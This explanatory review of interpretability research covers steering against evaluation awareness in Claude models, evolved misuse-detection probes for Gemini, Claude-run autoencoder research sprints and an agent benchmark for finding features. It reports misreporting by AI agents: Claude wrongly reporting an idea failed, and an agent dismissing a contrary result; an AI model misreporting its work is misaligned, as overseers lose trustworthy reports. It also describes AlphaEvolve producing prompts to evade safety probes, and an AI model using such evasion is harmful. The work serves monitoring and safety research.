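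An intervention can also produce activations unlike any that occur naturally, so the output may show only how the network responds to them. Very strong steering makes the text incoherent, but in less obvious cases the text may stay fluent.

Checking an activation's length isn't enough to rule this out. In the toy network, the patched activation (3, 2, 1) has a length of 3.7, between the natural lengths of 1.4 for an input of 1 and 7.1 for an input of 5. But no input can produce it, because every input makes h₂ zero and h₁ equal to h₃. *Whose Effect Is It?* makes the same point about learned patches, which can activate a hidden pathway while staying similar in size to natural activations. A better check is to compare the edited activation with many natural ones, taking into account how their components vary together. The researcher can also lower the strength until the activations look natural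 and see whether the behaviour still changes.

### One pair of prompts against ten SAE features

Simple steering vectors did at least as well as SAE features in this case. Google DeepMind's team reports that the best method was a vector from a single pair of prompts. The team had worked on SAEs and would have expected them to make it easier to steer against an abstract concept like evaluation awareness. Simple steering vectors also ranked above SAE features in AxBench.

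In the longer conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the SAE feature for fake or suspicious content and the prompt-pair vector for fictional as opposed to real scenarios stood out for increasing several kinds of misbehaviour. But the comparison between SAE features and prompt-pair vectors didn't control for length. The features all had the same length and the vectors had different lengths from these, so a vector may have done better partly because it was longer. A fair test would tune the strength of every direction on one set of scenarios, subject to the same limit on damage, and compare the directions on another set.

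For Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's researchers steered only with vectors built from prompts. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the SAE had also helped them decide what to investigate. When they compared early and final versions of the model, they found that features for fake and fictional content had grown stronger, and they didn't have to specify evaluation awareness in advance to find this. This result and the model's increasingly frequent remarks about being tested led them to make evaluation awareness their main focus.

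## Automated search for better probes and autoencoders

People designed the probes and SAEs in the experiments above, but in early 2026 two projects gave part of this work to language models. Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve, its system for improving programs, to search for better probes for detecting misuse of Gemini. David Chanin used Claude Opus 4.6 to improve an SAE. In both projects, a model proposed a design, a program trained and scored it, and the score guided the next proposal. This loop can try far more designs than a person can, so it is also more likely to find one that scores well by luck.

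### Evolving a probe for Gemini

The probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* read a user's prompt and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. A prompt can have up to about a million tokens, and the probe has to reduce all their activations to one number. The simplest design scores each token and averages the scores, but then a harmful request inside a large body of code hardly changes the average.

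An attention probe uses a weighted average instead. A small network first turns the activation of each token j into a shorter vector yⱼ. The probe has several heads, and each head k has a vector qₖ that sets the tokens' weights and a vector vₖ that sets their scores:

score = Σₖ [ Σⱼ exp(qₖ·yⱼ) (vₖ·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₖ·yⱼ) ]

This still fails on very long prompts. If one harmful token has a weight of 148 and each of 100,000 harmless tokens has a weight of 1, the harmful token gets only 0.15% of the total. The team's own solution, MultiMax, takes the highest-scoring token for each head and ignores the rest:

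score = Σₖ maxⱼ (vₖ·yⱼ)

AlphaEvolve started from a program for the attention probe. In each round, a language model read some of the best programs so far and wrote a changed version. An evaluator trained the new probe and measured its errors, and the programs with the lowest error became examples for later rounds. A single run tested about 2,500 designs.

The evaluator multiplied each error rate by a weight and took the largest result:

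error = max(200 FPR_ordinary, 40 FPR_long, 6.7 FPR_security, 4 FNR_short, 4 FNR_long)

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless prompts that the probe flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of attacks it misses. The first three terms cover ordinary prompts, long harmless prompts and harmless questions about security. According to the paper's main text, the search left out false alarms on long prompts, but the appendix gives them a weight of 40. Flagging 0.1% of ordinary prompts is penalised as heavily as missing 5% of attacks, since 200 × 0.001 and 4 × 0.05 both equal 0.2. Because only the largest term counts, a new design lowers the error only if it reduces that term.

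The search and the final comparison used the data differently:

| Data | In AlphaEvolve's search | In the final comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Short attacks and ordinary short prompts | 70% for training, 30% for validation | Training, validation and test |
| Conversations with several turns | Not used for training | Training and test |
| Long prompts | Validation | Test only |
| Known jailbreaks (tricks for getting past safeguards) | Not used | Test only |

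No prompt appeared in more than one of the final sets, and the team made the test data differ in kind from the validation data. For example, none of the ordinary prompts in the validation set were about coding, while all of those in the test set were.

The table shows one leak, since AlphaEvolve's designs had been selected partly for how they did on long prompts, which the final comparison reserved for testing. The team retrained the designs on the final training data. It doubts that the leak mattered much, because the designs also did well on another model, Gemma 2 9B, with public datasets. But those datasets don't test the change from short to long prompts, and the original attention probe did equally well on them.

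### What AlphaEvolve gained

Early in the run, AlphaEvolve rediscovered MultiMax. Its best program at that point took each head's highest score across tokens, then combined these scores using learned weights. The final program also used each head's lowest score and added gates that controlled how much each reading counted.

The team reports that the run closed about half the gap in test error between the attention probe and a perfect probe. The gain is smaller on the measure the team later adopted to compare all its probes. That measure is a weighted average, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on security questions:

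| Probe | Test error | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Known jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 6.18% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% |
| Attention probe (starting point) | 3.53% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| AlphaEvolve, early program | 2.87% | 7.8% | 1.1% | 42.3% |
| AlphaEvolve, final program | 2.53% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 11.3% |
| The team's selected design | 2.64% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
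| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 2.38% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 3.3% |

The fall from 3.53% to 2.53% is a 28% reduction. Both evolved probes caught most of the long attacks that the attention probe had missed, but they missed more known jailbreaks than it did, and the search's score hadn't included those. But on attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories, which were also outside the search, misses fell from 43% to 28%.

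The last row shows that an ordinary attention probe can handle long prompts if it is trained on them, but this training took 22 times the resources. The team's selected design takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It tied with AlphaEvolve's final program, winning 51% of the time when the researchers simulated repeating the whole comparison. AlphaEvolve's program beat the original attention probe in more than 96% of these simulations.

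The improvement also depends on the weight given to missed attacks, which the team first set to 1 instead of 5. With a weight of 1, the attention probe's error is 0.94% and AlphaEvolve's is 0.96%, so the gain disappears, even though the attention probe then misses 92% of long attacks. The researchers had to judge for themselves how bad it is to miss an attack compared with flagging a harmless prompt.

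The search's progress was also partly luck. The weighted validation error dropped sharply early in the run, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* attributes much of this drop to "climbing randomness". Training starts from random numbers set by a seed, and some seeds happen to do better on the chosen score. The evolved programs improved less on the test data than the validation errors suggested. To reduce the noise, the team had the evaluator train each design from several seeds.

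For the final comparison, the team trained each probe from 100 seeds, kept the seed with the lowest validation error and reported its test error. This lowered the test error relative to the median seed by 0.8 percentage points on average, but by only 0.3 points for the typical design. For one design, the chosen seed had a slightly higher test error than the median seed. The choice of design mattered much more, as the median seed's test error ranged from 2.5% for the best design to 6.4% for the averaged linear probe.

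### The best of 100 equal designs

Selection noise can make a search appear to find a better design when all the designs are equally good. Suppose a search tests 100 designs that all have a true score of 0.90, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The search keeps the design with the highest measured score. On average, the highest of 100 such scores is 2.5 standard deviations above the true value, so the selected design appears to score 0.925. On fresh data, it will average 0.90.

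If κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal variables and e is the standard deviation of the measurement error, the false gain is

κe

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give κ as about 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16, 2.5 for 100 and 3.5 for 2,500. Going from 100 equally good designs to 2,500 would raise the false gain only from 0.025 to 0.035. Measuring each of the 100 designs four times and averaging would halve the false gain for 100 designs to about 0.0125, but would take 400 measurements instead of 100.

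In practice, some designs really are better than others. If their true scores have a standard deviation of s and the measurement errors are independent, the formula in Hu and Tang for how much the winner's gain is overstated becomes

κe² / √(s² + e²)

With s and e both at 0.01, the best-scoring of 100 designs appears to be 0.035 above average, but only half of that difference is real. With s at 0.03 and e unchanged, it appears to be 0.079 above average, and 0.071 of that is real. A noisy search can find good designs while overestimating how good they are. The overestimate is largest when the designs are nearly equal, as they often are once a search has made the easy improvements.

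A loop that reuses the same test questions in every round can accumulate these errors. Hu and Tang had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the loop adopted the best one if it scored higher than the current version. The final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 separate questions when the loop used 16 test questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it used 256.

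Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite didn't reliably lead to better final instructions, but reporting the gain on new questions did help. When Hu and Tang scored the first and last versions on 64 questions that the loop had never used, the estimated gain was no longer biased on average, although a typical single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

### Claude's research sprints

Chanin's project used a benchmark on which noise is a much smaller problem. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers can't check directly whether an SAE has found them. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) therefore generated artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions:

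h = b + Σ cᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is its strength, which is zero for most features, and b is a constant. On average, 34 features are active at once. The data is meant to resemble a language model's, so some features tend to occur together, and about two-thirds of all features belong to hierarchies. For example, a feature for golden retrievers could be active only when the feature for dogs is. The SAE has 4,096 features, fewer than the data has, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer features than the models do.

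The benchmark has two main measures of whether the SAE has found the true features. The first pairs each SAE feature with the true feature whose direction is most similar, then uses the F1 score, which counts false alarms and misses equally, to measure how well the SAE feature predicts when the true feature is active. The second, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), pairs SAE features with true features one to one and averages the cosine similarity of their directions. The best SAE that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested had an F1 of about 0.88. It was a Matryoshka SAE, which is trained to reconstruct activations from its first few features alone as well as from the full set. Probes trained on the correct labels, which SAEs are trained without, reached an F1 of 0.974.

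In March 2026, Chanin gave Claude Opus 4.6 a file that described the task and listed some ideas, then prompted it repeatedly to follow the file. In each "research sprint", Claude chose an idea, wrote the code, trained an SAE for about 20 minutes and wrote a report. Chanin occasionally edited the list of ideas. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and reached 0.97 within another day. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. The practical limit for MCC seems to be about 0.87, which Chanin found by giving a decoder of the same size the true feature strengths, so that it only had to learn the directions.

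Chanin had hinted at some of the changes that helped. One was to start training with more active features and gradually reduce the number. Another was to stop most of the nested parts of the Matryoshka SAE from influencing one another during training. Both were already options in Chanin's code, and Chanin had mentioned the second in the task file.

Claude came up with two other changes after searching the literature. The smaller one gives more weight to activations that the SAE reconstructs badly, and comes from a paper on SAEs for rare concepts. The other, which impressed Chanin most, adapts an algorithm from *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, a 2010 paper by Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun.

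### Correcting the first reading

An ordinary SAE computes the strengths of all its features from the activation in one step, so an active feature can make an inactive one with an overlapping direction appear active. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Only the first is active, with a strength of 5, so the activation is (5, 0). A simple encoder that projects the activation onto each direction gets strengths of 5 and 3, although the second feature's true strength is 0.

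The reconstruction shows that something is wrong. Adding 5 units of the first direction and 3 of the second gives (6.8, 2.4), which misses the true activation by (−1.8, −2.4). Reading this error along the same two directions gives −1.8 and −3. The SAE can then add a fraction η of these readings to its first estimate:

f ← f + η E(h − ĥ)

E is the encoder's matrix. With η at 0.3, the false strength falls by 30% to 2.1, and the true one by only 11% to 4.46. Repeating the correction many times would bring the true strength to 5 and the false one to 0.

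Classical algorithms repeat the correction many times, setting small strengths to zero along the way. Gregor and LeCun trained a network to get a similar result in a few steps. In Claude's version, the SAE uses its own encoder for the correction and keeps only the strongest features. One correction with η at 0.3 worked best. With more than three corrections, the SAE reconstructed activations better but matched the true features less well.

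Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found the same problem in another kind of SAE, which picks its features one at a time to explain what the earlier ones left unexplained. This SAE had the best reconstructions but poor F1 and MCC scores. When they increased the overlap between the true features, its reconstructions improved while both scores fell. A search that minimised only reconstruction error would have favoured designs like this.

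Claude also misjudged some of its experiments. In one sprint, a bug kept the SAE from using the new idea, and Claude confidently reported that the idea didn't work. It found the bug and repeated the sprint only after Chanin suggested checking whether the code was running. A held-out test can expose a false gain, but it wouldn't have caught this error, because a loop normally doesn't retest rejected ideas.

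Claude also tended to keep building on the first changes that seemed to work, and needed some prompting to try very different ones. Chanin suspected this was because Claude saw the reports of earlier sprints, and suggested generating ideas in a separate session.

### Noise or overfitting?

Arthur Conmy, a co-lead author of the Gemini study, objected that Chanin's loop seemed to optimise directly for the score it reported. Conmy suspects that many claimed gains from automated research are noise, because AI systems can try far more ideas than people can. Conmy's example was an automated search by Andrej Karpathy whose last improvement came from changing the random seed.

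Chanin agreed that such searches often optimise for noise, and had probably done so to some extent here. But Chanin thought they could be worthwhile even if 90% of their results were noise, as long as the rest contained a real insight or gave a researcher new ideas.

But selection noise can't plausibly explain most of the rise in F1. If 100 designs were equally good, the measurement error would need a standard deviation of about 0.036 for the top-scoring one to look 0.09 better than it is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained each of their SAEs from five seeds, and for most designs the spread between seeds was too small to see on their graphs. Some of the smaller changes may still be noise.

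More seriously, Claude may have fitted the design to this particular set of artificial features. Fresh activations wouldn't reveal this, because they would come from the same features, with the same hierarchies and correlations. Chanin suspected this had happened to some extent and planned to test the design on artificial datasets with different properties.

Another researcher's team of Claude agents, working on the same task, reached an F1 of 0.989 with a different method, which removes active features that the reconstruction doesn't need. That is higher than the supervised probes' score of 0.974, which Chanin had treated as a ceiling. But the two scores may be averages over different features. The probes' score is averaged over the 4,096 most common true features, while an SAE's is averaged over whichever true features its own features match.

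Results on the benchmark also depend on how researchers set up the SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Matryoshka SAEs were the worst match of four designs, with an average similarity of 0.375 when 100 features were active, compared with 0.825 for a Top-K SAE. However, 100 is about three times the true number of active features, and the study used different training settings and a somewhat different measure of similarity.

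### From artificial features to language models

Chanin then tried the changes on SAEs for real language models, with mixed results. The correction step seemed to break the SAE when η was 0.3, and at lower values Chanin couldn't distinguish its effect from noise. A proper test needs several seeds and sparsity levels, and the measures in SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, often give conflicting results. Testing one change can easily cost $1,000 or more in computing.

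Two months later, Chanin published the audit of SAE benchmarks discussed earlier, which shows why such tests need a lot of compute. Only seven of its 34 measures reliably distinguished similar SAEs, and four of those measure how well the SAE reconstructs activations. On many of the other measures, which SAE scored best depended on the training seed.

The measure closest to a test of causal effects is one of the unreliable ones. It changes SAE features to change what the model predicts about something, such as which country a city is in. Its scores from five runs on the same SAE had a standard deviation of 0.019, so two SAEs' scores have to differ by about 0.075 before one run of each can tell them apart. If an agent used this score to choose the best of 100 equally good SAEs, the chosen one would look almost 0.05 better than it was.

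*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, October 2026) described a system from Sakana AI that ran a search like this on real language models. Its agents had to improve an SAE's reconstructions without increasing the number of active features. In the run whose write-up an AI reviewer rated highest, Claude Opus 5 replaced the one-step encoder with two rounds of feature selection followed by four learned corrections. Like the correction in Chanin's project, these steps refine a first estimate of the features.

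The new SAE's reconstruction error on held-out data was 28.8–53.8% lower than that of comparable SAEs, but training took about 40 times as long. A measure based on altering selected features got worse, so Lange and colleagues don't claim that the SAE became more interpretable. The measure was probably SAEBench's "targeted probe perturbation", which Chanin found can get worse simply because an SAE has trained for longer. If so, the worse score isn't good evidence that the SAE itself got worse.

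*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* recommends that anyone proposing a new SAE design also train versions whose encoder or decoder stays at or close to its starting values. If these versions score as well as the new SAE, the score doesn't show that the SAE has learned meaningful features. An agent could easily run this check in every sprint, though the extra training would need more computing power.

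### Tuning, recombining and choosing the score

Some of the gains in these projects came from tuning settings, such as the size of the correction step or the number of active features at each stage of training. Others came from combining existing ideas. Taking a maximum over parts of a text is a well-established technique, and AlphaEvolve's early program applied it to the heads of an attention probe. Claude combined Gregor and LeCun's algorithm with a Matryoshka SAE.

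Chanin hadn't known about the 2010 algorithm, but thought the combination would be obvious to an expert in both fields. Conmy added that interpretability researchers had already worked with similar classical algorithms in 2024. But few researchers know both fields well, and Claude turned an idea from an old paper into a working SAE without being asked.

In both projects, researchers rather than the models chose how to measure success. Google DeepMind's researchers set the error weights for the probes and later changed them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso decided which properties of language models their artificial features should imitate and what would count as finding a feature. Nobody asked AlphaEvolve or Claude to propose a better measure, so these projects don't show whether either model could.

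A flawed score can misdirect a search. The Gemini team also used AlphaEvolve to write prompts that would get past the probes and make Gemini give harmful answers. The evaluator initially counted a missing answer as a success, and AlphaEvolve sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers. The team fixed this by counting a missing answer as a failure. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that such surprises were common. It recommends starting with small runs and tracking measures that the search isn't optimising.

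The scores in both main searches also did not measure causal effects on a model's output. The score for the Gemini probes depends only on which prompts they flag, which is enough for an alarm. Chanin's benchmark has no language model, so there is no output to change. An SAE design could reach an F1 of 0.97 there and still produce features in a real model that have little effect when amplified, like Arad and colleagues' "primary" feature. To search for features that do have an effect, an agent has to steer a real model and have the model's replies scored, as agents do in SAEScientist-Bench.

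## SAEScientist-Bench: AI agents searching for features

In September 2026, Yuqiao Tan and three colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences published *SAEScientist-Bench*, which tests whether AI agents can find the one feature in an already trained SAE that best represents a given concept. Part of the agent's score depends on whether that feature changes the model's replies. The best agents found features that detect their concepts almost as well as an expert's choice, but steer the model only about half as well.

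### One concept, 131,072 candidates

The model is Gemma-2-9B-IT, the version of Gemma 2 9B trained to follow instructions. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released SAEs trained on this version and on the original. The benchmark uses dictionaries of 131,072 features at layers 9 and 20. It has 20 tasks covering 17 concepts, including cats, six languages, job postings and drug doses. Three concepts, including tax filing, have a task at each layer.

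The agent starts with a description of the concept. It writes its own test texts and sends up to 64 of them per request. It can ask which features respond most strongly to each text, or how strongly particular features respond. The response gives each feature's activation and its rank by activation among all the features. To find a feature for Portuguese, an agent might send a Portuguese sentence, its Spanish translation and an English sentence about Portugal, and look for a feature that activates only on the Portuguese sentence. The agent can make as many requests as it likes within an hour, and then submits one feature.

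An evaluator then tests that feature on 20 texts and 20 prompts that the agent hasn't seen. Eight of the texts express the concept, eight are easy to confuse with it, and four are unrelated. The evaluator compares the result with an expert feature's. For cats, the expert feature is one that Neuronpedia offers as a steering preset. For the other concepts, Tan and colleagues say they chose features based on their responses to sample texts.

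### The three scores

The first score, Rank, measures how prominent the feature is when the model reads about the concept. The evaluator averages the feature's three highest token activations on each of the eight concept texts, finds its position in the dictionary, and averages the eight positions. If r is this average for the agent's feature and rₑ is the average for the expert's, then

Rank = 100 × 2rₑ / (r + rₑ)

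If the expert's feature has an average position of 2 and the agent's has an average position of 100, Rank is 100 × 4/102, or about 3.9. A feature as prominent as the expert's scores 100, and a more prominent one can score up to 200. The score is very sensitive to a single miss, because a feature that doesn't fire on a text gets the last position, 131,072. Missing one text in eight therefore makes the average position at least 16,384.

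The second score measures selectivity. Eight concept texts and twelve controls make 96 pairs, and AUROC is the share that the feature puts in the right order, with half a point for ties:

Selectivity = 100 × max(0, 2 × AUROC − 1)

Guessing gives a selectivity of 0. In one search for a Portuguese feature, Claude Opus 4.8 submitted a feature that ranked 92 of the 96 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.958 and a selectivity of 91.7. The errors all came from an English sentence about the Portuguese words "uma" and "não", which activated the feature more strongly than four of the Portuguese sentences did.

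For the third score, Gemma answers each of the 20 prompts without steering, with the feature's direction added at every token, and with a random direction of equal length added instead. GPT-4o rates how strongly each reply expresses the concept, from 0 to 4. If the average ratings are T for the feature, T₀ without steering and Tᵣ for the random direction, then

Steering = 100 × max(0, T − max(T₀, Tᵣ)) / 4

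A rating of 3.6 against controls of 0.1 and 0.2 gives 100 × 3.4/4 = 85. GPT-4o also rates whether the reply did what the prompt asked and flags broken text, but neither judgement affects the score. A reply that ignores its instruction can therefore get full marks, whereas it would score zero in AxBench, so the two benchmarks' steering scores aren't comparable.

The overall score is the average of the three.

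### Ten agents against the expert

Each agent searched for all 20 features three times. The table gives the averages, with the standard deviation across the three runs after the ± sign:

| Agent | Overall | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Requests per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert features | 85.6 | 100 | 98.9 | 57.8 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 65.8 ± 1.9 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 ± 2.0 | 4.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.4 ± 0.4 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 ± 2.0 | 8.9 |
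| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.0 ± 2.2 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 ± 2.7 | 6.8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.9 ± 1.0 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 ± 3.4 | 8.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.6 ± 5.4 | 70.3 | 90.9 | 26.6 ± 7.1 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.6 ± 0.6 | 69.5 | 86.8 | 22.4 ± 1.4 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.3 ± 0.9 | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 ± 3.4 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.3 ± 2.8 | 55.6 | 84.2 | 23.2 ± 3.5 | 4.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.3 ± 2.6 | 47.7 | 84.9 | 24.3 ± 1.7 | 5.3 |
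| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.3 ± 7.4 | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 ± 5.8 | 8.1 |

The top agents are hard to rank given the variation between runs. The three highest overall scores are within 0.8 points of one another, and the five highest steering scores are within 2.5 points. But every agent scores more than 26 points below the expert features on steering, a gap far larger than the variation between runs.

The overall score also depends heavily on Rank. GPT-5.6 Sol trails Kimi K3 by 8.5 points overall, but would trail by only 1.5 if the score were the average of selectivity and steering. Prominence matters to someone looking for the model's main representation of a concept, but may not matter to someone who needs a feature for detection or steering.

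Agents often chose different features when they repeated a task. All three runs ended with the same feature on only 20% to 55% of the tasks, depending on the agent.

### "Copycat" and "Catalytic"

In the cat task, Claude Opus 5 found a feature that fired at 32.9 on a sentence about a cat sleeping on a windowsill, more strongly than any other feature. The expert feature fired at 31.0. To tell the two apart, Opus 5 wrote texts that contain the letters "cat" but are not about cats. On "Copycat killer", the first feature fired at 44.0 and the expert feature at 1.3. On "Catalytic converter", the first feature fired at 24.5 and the expert feature did not fire. Opus 5 rejected the first feature and submitted the expert one.

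Tan and colleagues are probably wrong to conclude that the rejected feature detects the letters "cat". A feature with the same number, 19127, appears in one of Kimi K3's searches for Portuguese, which used the same layer and dictionary size. There it fired at 35.3 on an English passage about shopping at a market and at 39.8 on the Spanish translation. Neither passage mentions cats or contains the letters "cat". If this is the same feature, it responds to a wide range of text. Opus 5 was right to reject the feature, but all of Opus 5's controls contained "cat", so they couldn't distinguish a detector of those letters from a feature that fires on almost anything.

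### Four searches for Portuguese

In another search, Claude Opus 5 designed a good test and then seems to have ignored the result. It wrote Portuguese, Spanish and English versions of a passage about going to a bakery. The feature it submitted fired more strongly on the English version (4.5) than on the Portuguese one (3.8). On the evaluator's texts, this feature missed two of the eight Portuguese sentences, which brought its Rank down to 0.08. Its selectivity was 41.7 and its steering score was 0. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 submitted the same feature in the same round.

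GPT-5.6 Sol searched more carefully. It first asked for the 80 most active features on each of eight Portuguese passages, then widened the search to the top 500. The feature it eventually chose wasn't in any of the first eight lists. It compared this feature with two others on new texts:

| Text | Expert feature | Feature chosen by three other agents | Sol's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese passage about Sunday mornings | 21.0 | 33.8 | 7.0 |
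| Portuguese request for a restaurant table | 26.8 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
| English passage about the Portuguese language | 33.7 | 3.4 | 0.0 |
| Spanish translation of the Sunday passage | 0.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

The middle feature responds strongly to some Portuguese text and not at all to the rest, as the restaurant request shows. Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna submitted this feature, which scored 0 for steering. Sol's feature was perfectly selective on the evaluator's texts and scored 88.8 for steering, slightly above the expert feature's 85. But its average position in the dictionary was 643, compared with 13 for the expert feature, so its Rank was 4.0 and its overall score was 64.2.

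Kimi K3 found the expert feature itself. It rejected another candidate because that feature also fired on Catalan, with an activation of 26.9, compared with 0.7 for the expert feature.

In this round, three of the ten agents submitted a feature that made Gemma answer in Portuguese. The other seven agents' features did not do so on any of the 20 prompts.

### Notes without symptoms

GLM-5.2 had to find a feature for descriptions of a patient's symptoms. It ruled out three candidates by testing them on well-chosen texts. One fired on anything medical, including hospital scheduling. Another fired on a headache but not a sore throat, and the third fired more strongly on a customer's complaint about a damaged product than on real symptoms.

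GLM-5.2 then tested its preferred feature on notes about a 55-year-old accountant who had no symptoms. The notes mentioned only the accountant's family, job and father's death from a heart attack. The feature fired at 70.3. GLM-5.2 called this negligible in its report and submitted the feature anyway.

When steered with the feature and asked to introduce itself in two sentences, Gemma described itself as a 32-year-old man with high blood pressure and diabetes, then switched to the third person and listed key findings. The reply includes a symptom, shortness of breath, but reads like a whole patient record. This fits the response that GLM-5.2 had dismissed.

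### Search habits

Agents searched in very different ways. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote an average of 115 different texts per search but tested only 20 features on them. Claude Opus 5 tested 80 features on 78 texts. Kimi K3 tested 32 features on 39 texts, and after testing candidates it went back to look for new ones in only 17% of searches, compared with 88% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Agents that made more requests didn't tend to find better features. Gemini 3.8 Flash made more than four times as many requests as Kimi K3 but came sixth overall and ninth for steering. Across the ten agents, the rank correlation between number of requests and score is about 0.02 overall and about −0.1 for steering. These correlations compare different models, so any one model might still do better with more requests.

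The two Claude 5 models usually found the expert feature but often didn't submit it. It appeared in the results of 57 of Opus 5's 60 searches and 54 of Sonnet 5's, and they submitted it in 25 and 24, respectively. Opus 5 measured the feature directly and then chose a different one in 27 searches, while Sonnet 5 did this in 9. In 21 searches, Sonnet 5 never tested the feature even though it appeared in the results.

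### The expert features as a yardstick

Agents sometimes chose a feature with a higher steering score than the expert's. In nine searches for a real-estate listings feature, Sol, Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3 never submitted the expert feature, which scored 39.4. They chose a feature that scored 90.0 in seven of the searches, and Kimi K3 chose one that scored 94.4 in another.

Sol and Grok had considered Kimi's feature and rejected it because it also fired on advertisements for other things. But on the evaluator's texts, Kimi's feature separated listings from controls perfectly, while the feature they preferred had an AUROC of 0.917. Steering with Kimi's feature broke 52.5% of the replies, compared with 32.5% for theirs, but the steering score doesn't count broken replies.

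The selectivity scores favour the expert features because Tan and colleagues checked them on the same 20 texts per task when building the benchmark, while agents never saw those texts. Some of the six-point gap in selectivity between the best agent and the expert features may come from this reuse. The expert feature for Portuguese has a selectivity of 100, although in Sol's test it fired more strongly on English text about Portuguese than on either Portuguese passage. The benchmark's controls include similar English sentences, but they happen to activate it less. The steering prompts are separate, so the reuse doesn't directly affect the steering gap.

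### Could the judge or the choice of layers explain the gap?

One model produces all the steering ratings, and *SAEScientist-Bench* does not compare them with human ratings. Similar judges agree with people only moderately, about as well as people agree with one another. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) cites a check of AxBench's judge in which five people each rated 30 replies. The correlation was 0.57 between people and 0.58 between the judge and people. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compares a judge's ratings with the researchers' own ratings of 1,200 steered texts and finds adequate agreement on concept and fluency but less on instruction-following. The steering score in *SAEScientist-Bench* uses only the concept rating.

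The scores for the Portuguese replies still show some noise. With Sol's feature, Gemma explained web requests entirely in Portuguese, but GPT-4o gave the reply an average of only 2.5 out of 4 for being in Portuguese. The expert feature's reply to the same prompt was also in Portuguese and got 4. Errors like these could change the ranking of agents with similar scores, but they would explain the gap with the expert features only if they consistently lowered the scores of the agents' features. Many of the agents' features also failed in ways that are hard to misjudge, such as leaving the reply in English.

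A bigger limitation is that the benchmark covers only one model and two layers. Both layers are in the first half of Gemma's 42, where Arad and colleagues found few output features, so an agent searching a later layer might find good steering features more easily. The agents also had to submit a single feature, even though a concept may be spread over several. But the expert features are also single features from the same two layers, so neither restriction explains why they steer better than the agents' features.

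### Frozen and calibrated strengths

For the expert feature, the evaluator uses a steering strength fixed in advance for each task. For any other feature, it tries five strengths, from half to one and a half times the expert's, on five practice prompts. It keeps only the strengths at which at least 90% of the replies pass an automatic check for broken text, which with five prompts means that all five must pass. From these, it picks the strength that produces the most keywords for the concept, or the weakest of them if there is a tie. If all five strengths fail the check, it tries weaker ones.

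This could bias the comparison in either direction. Tuning the strength helps the agents' features, but only they have to pass the check for broken text. Since the score ignores broken text, an expert feature could score higher by being steered harder than the check would allow.

Features can need different steering strengths. When Khan and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B towards refusal at layer 20, 88 of 100 features produced the required rise in refusals at strengths between 2 and 10, and the other 12 didn't produce it even at 20. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) adds that small changes in strength can have disproportionate effects. The evaluator's five main strengths span only a factor of three, so the evaluator could miss the best strength for some features.

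Claude Opus 5 submitted the expert feature in 25 of its 60 searches, and in those the steering gap is zero. Its average over all 60 is still 28.8 points below the expert's, so in the other 35 searches its features must have scored about 49 points (28.8 × 60/35) less, on average, than the expert features on the same tasks.

Weak steering probably accounts for little of this. On the 13 tasks where every agent submitted something other than the expert feature at least once, these alternatives broke between 21% and 32% of the replies, and the average rating for following the prompt was only about 1 out of 4. Most of them seem to have been steered hard enough to damage the text without bringing out the concept. For example, the evaluator steered Luna's Portuguese feature at half the expert feature's strength, and Gemma was already dropping words and repeating itself while still writing in English.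 Sol's and Opus 4.8's features were steered at the same strength as the expert's, and all three worked about equally well.

In the real-estate task, the frozen strength may have made the expert feature perform worse. Replies produced with it got 0.5 out of 4 for following the prompt, less than half the rating for the agents' features, which suggests that the strength was too high. Tuning the expert features too could therefore widen the gap.

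A fairer comparison would use the same rule to set the strength of every feature. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, tested each of its 40 most promising features at 15 strengths and took the highest at which no more than 10% of the replies were incoherent. Applying such a procedure to the benchmark's expert features and the agents' features would show directly how much of the gap is due to strength.

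### Choosing without steering

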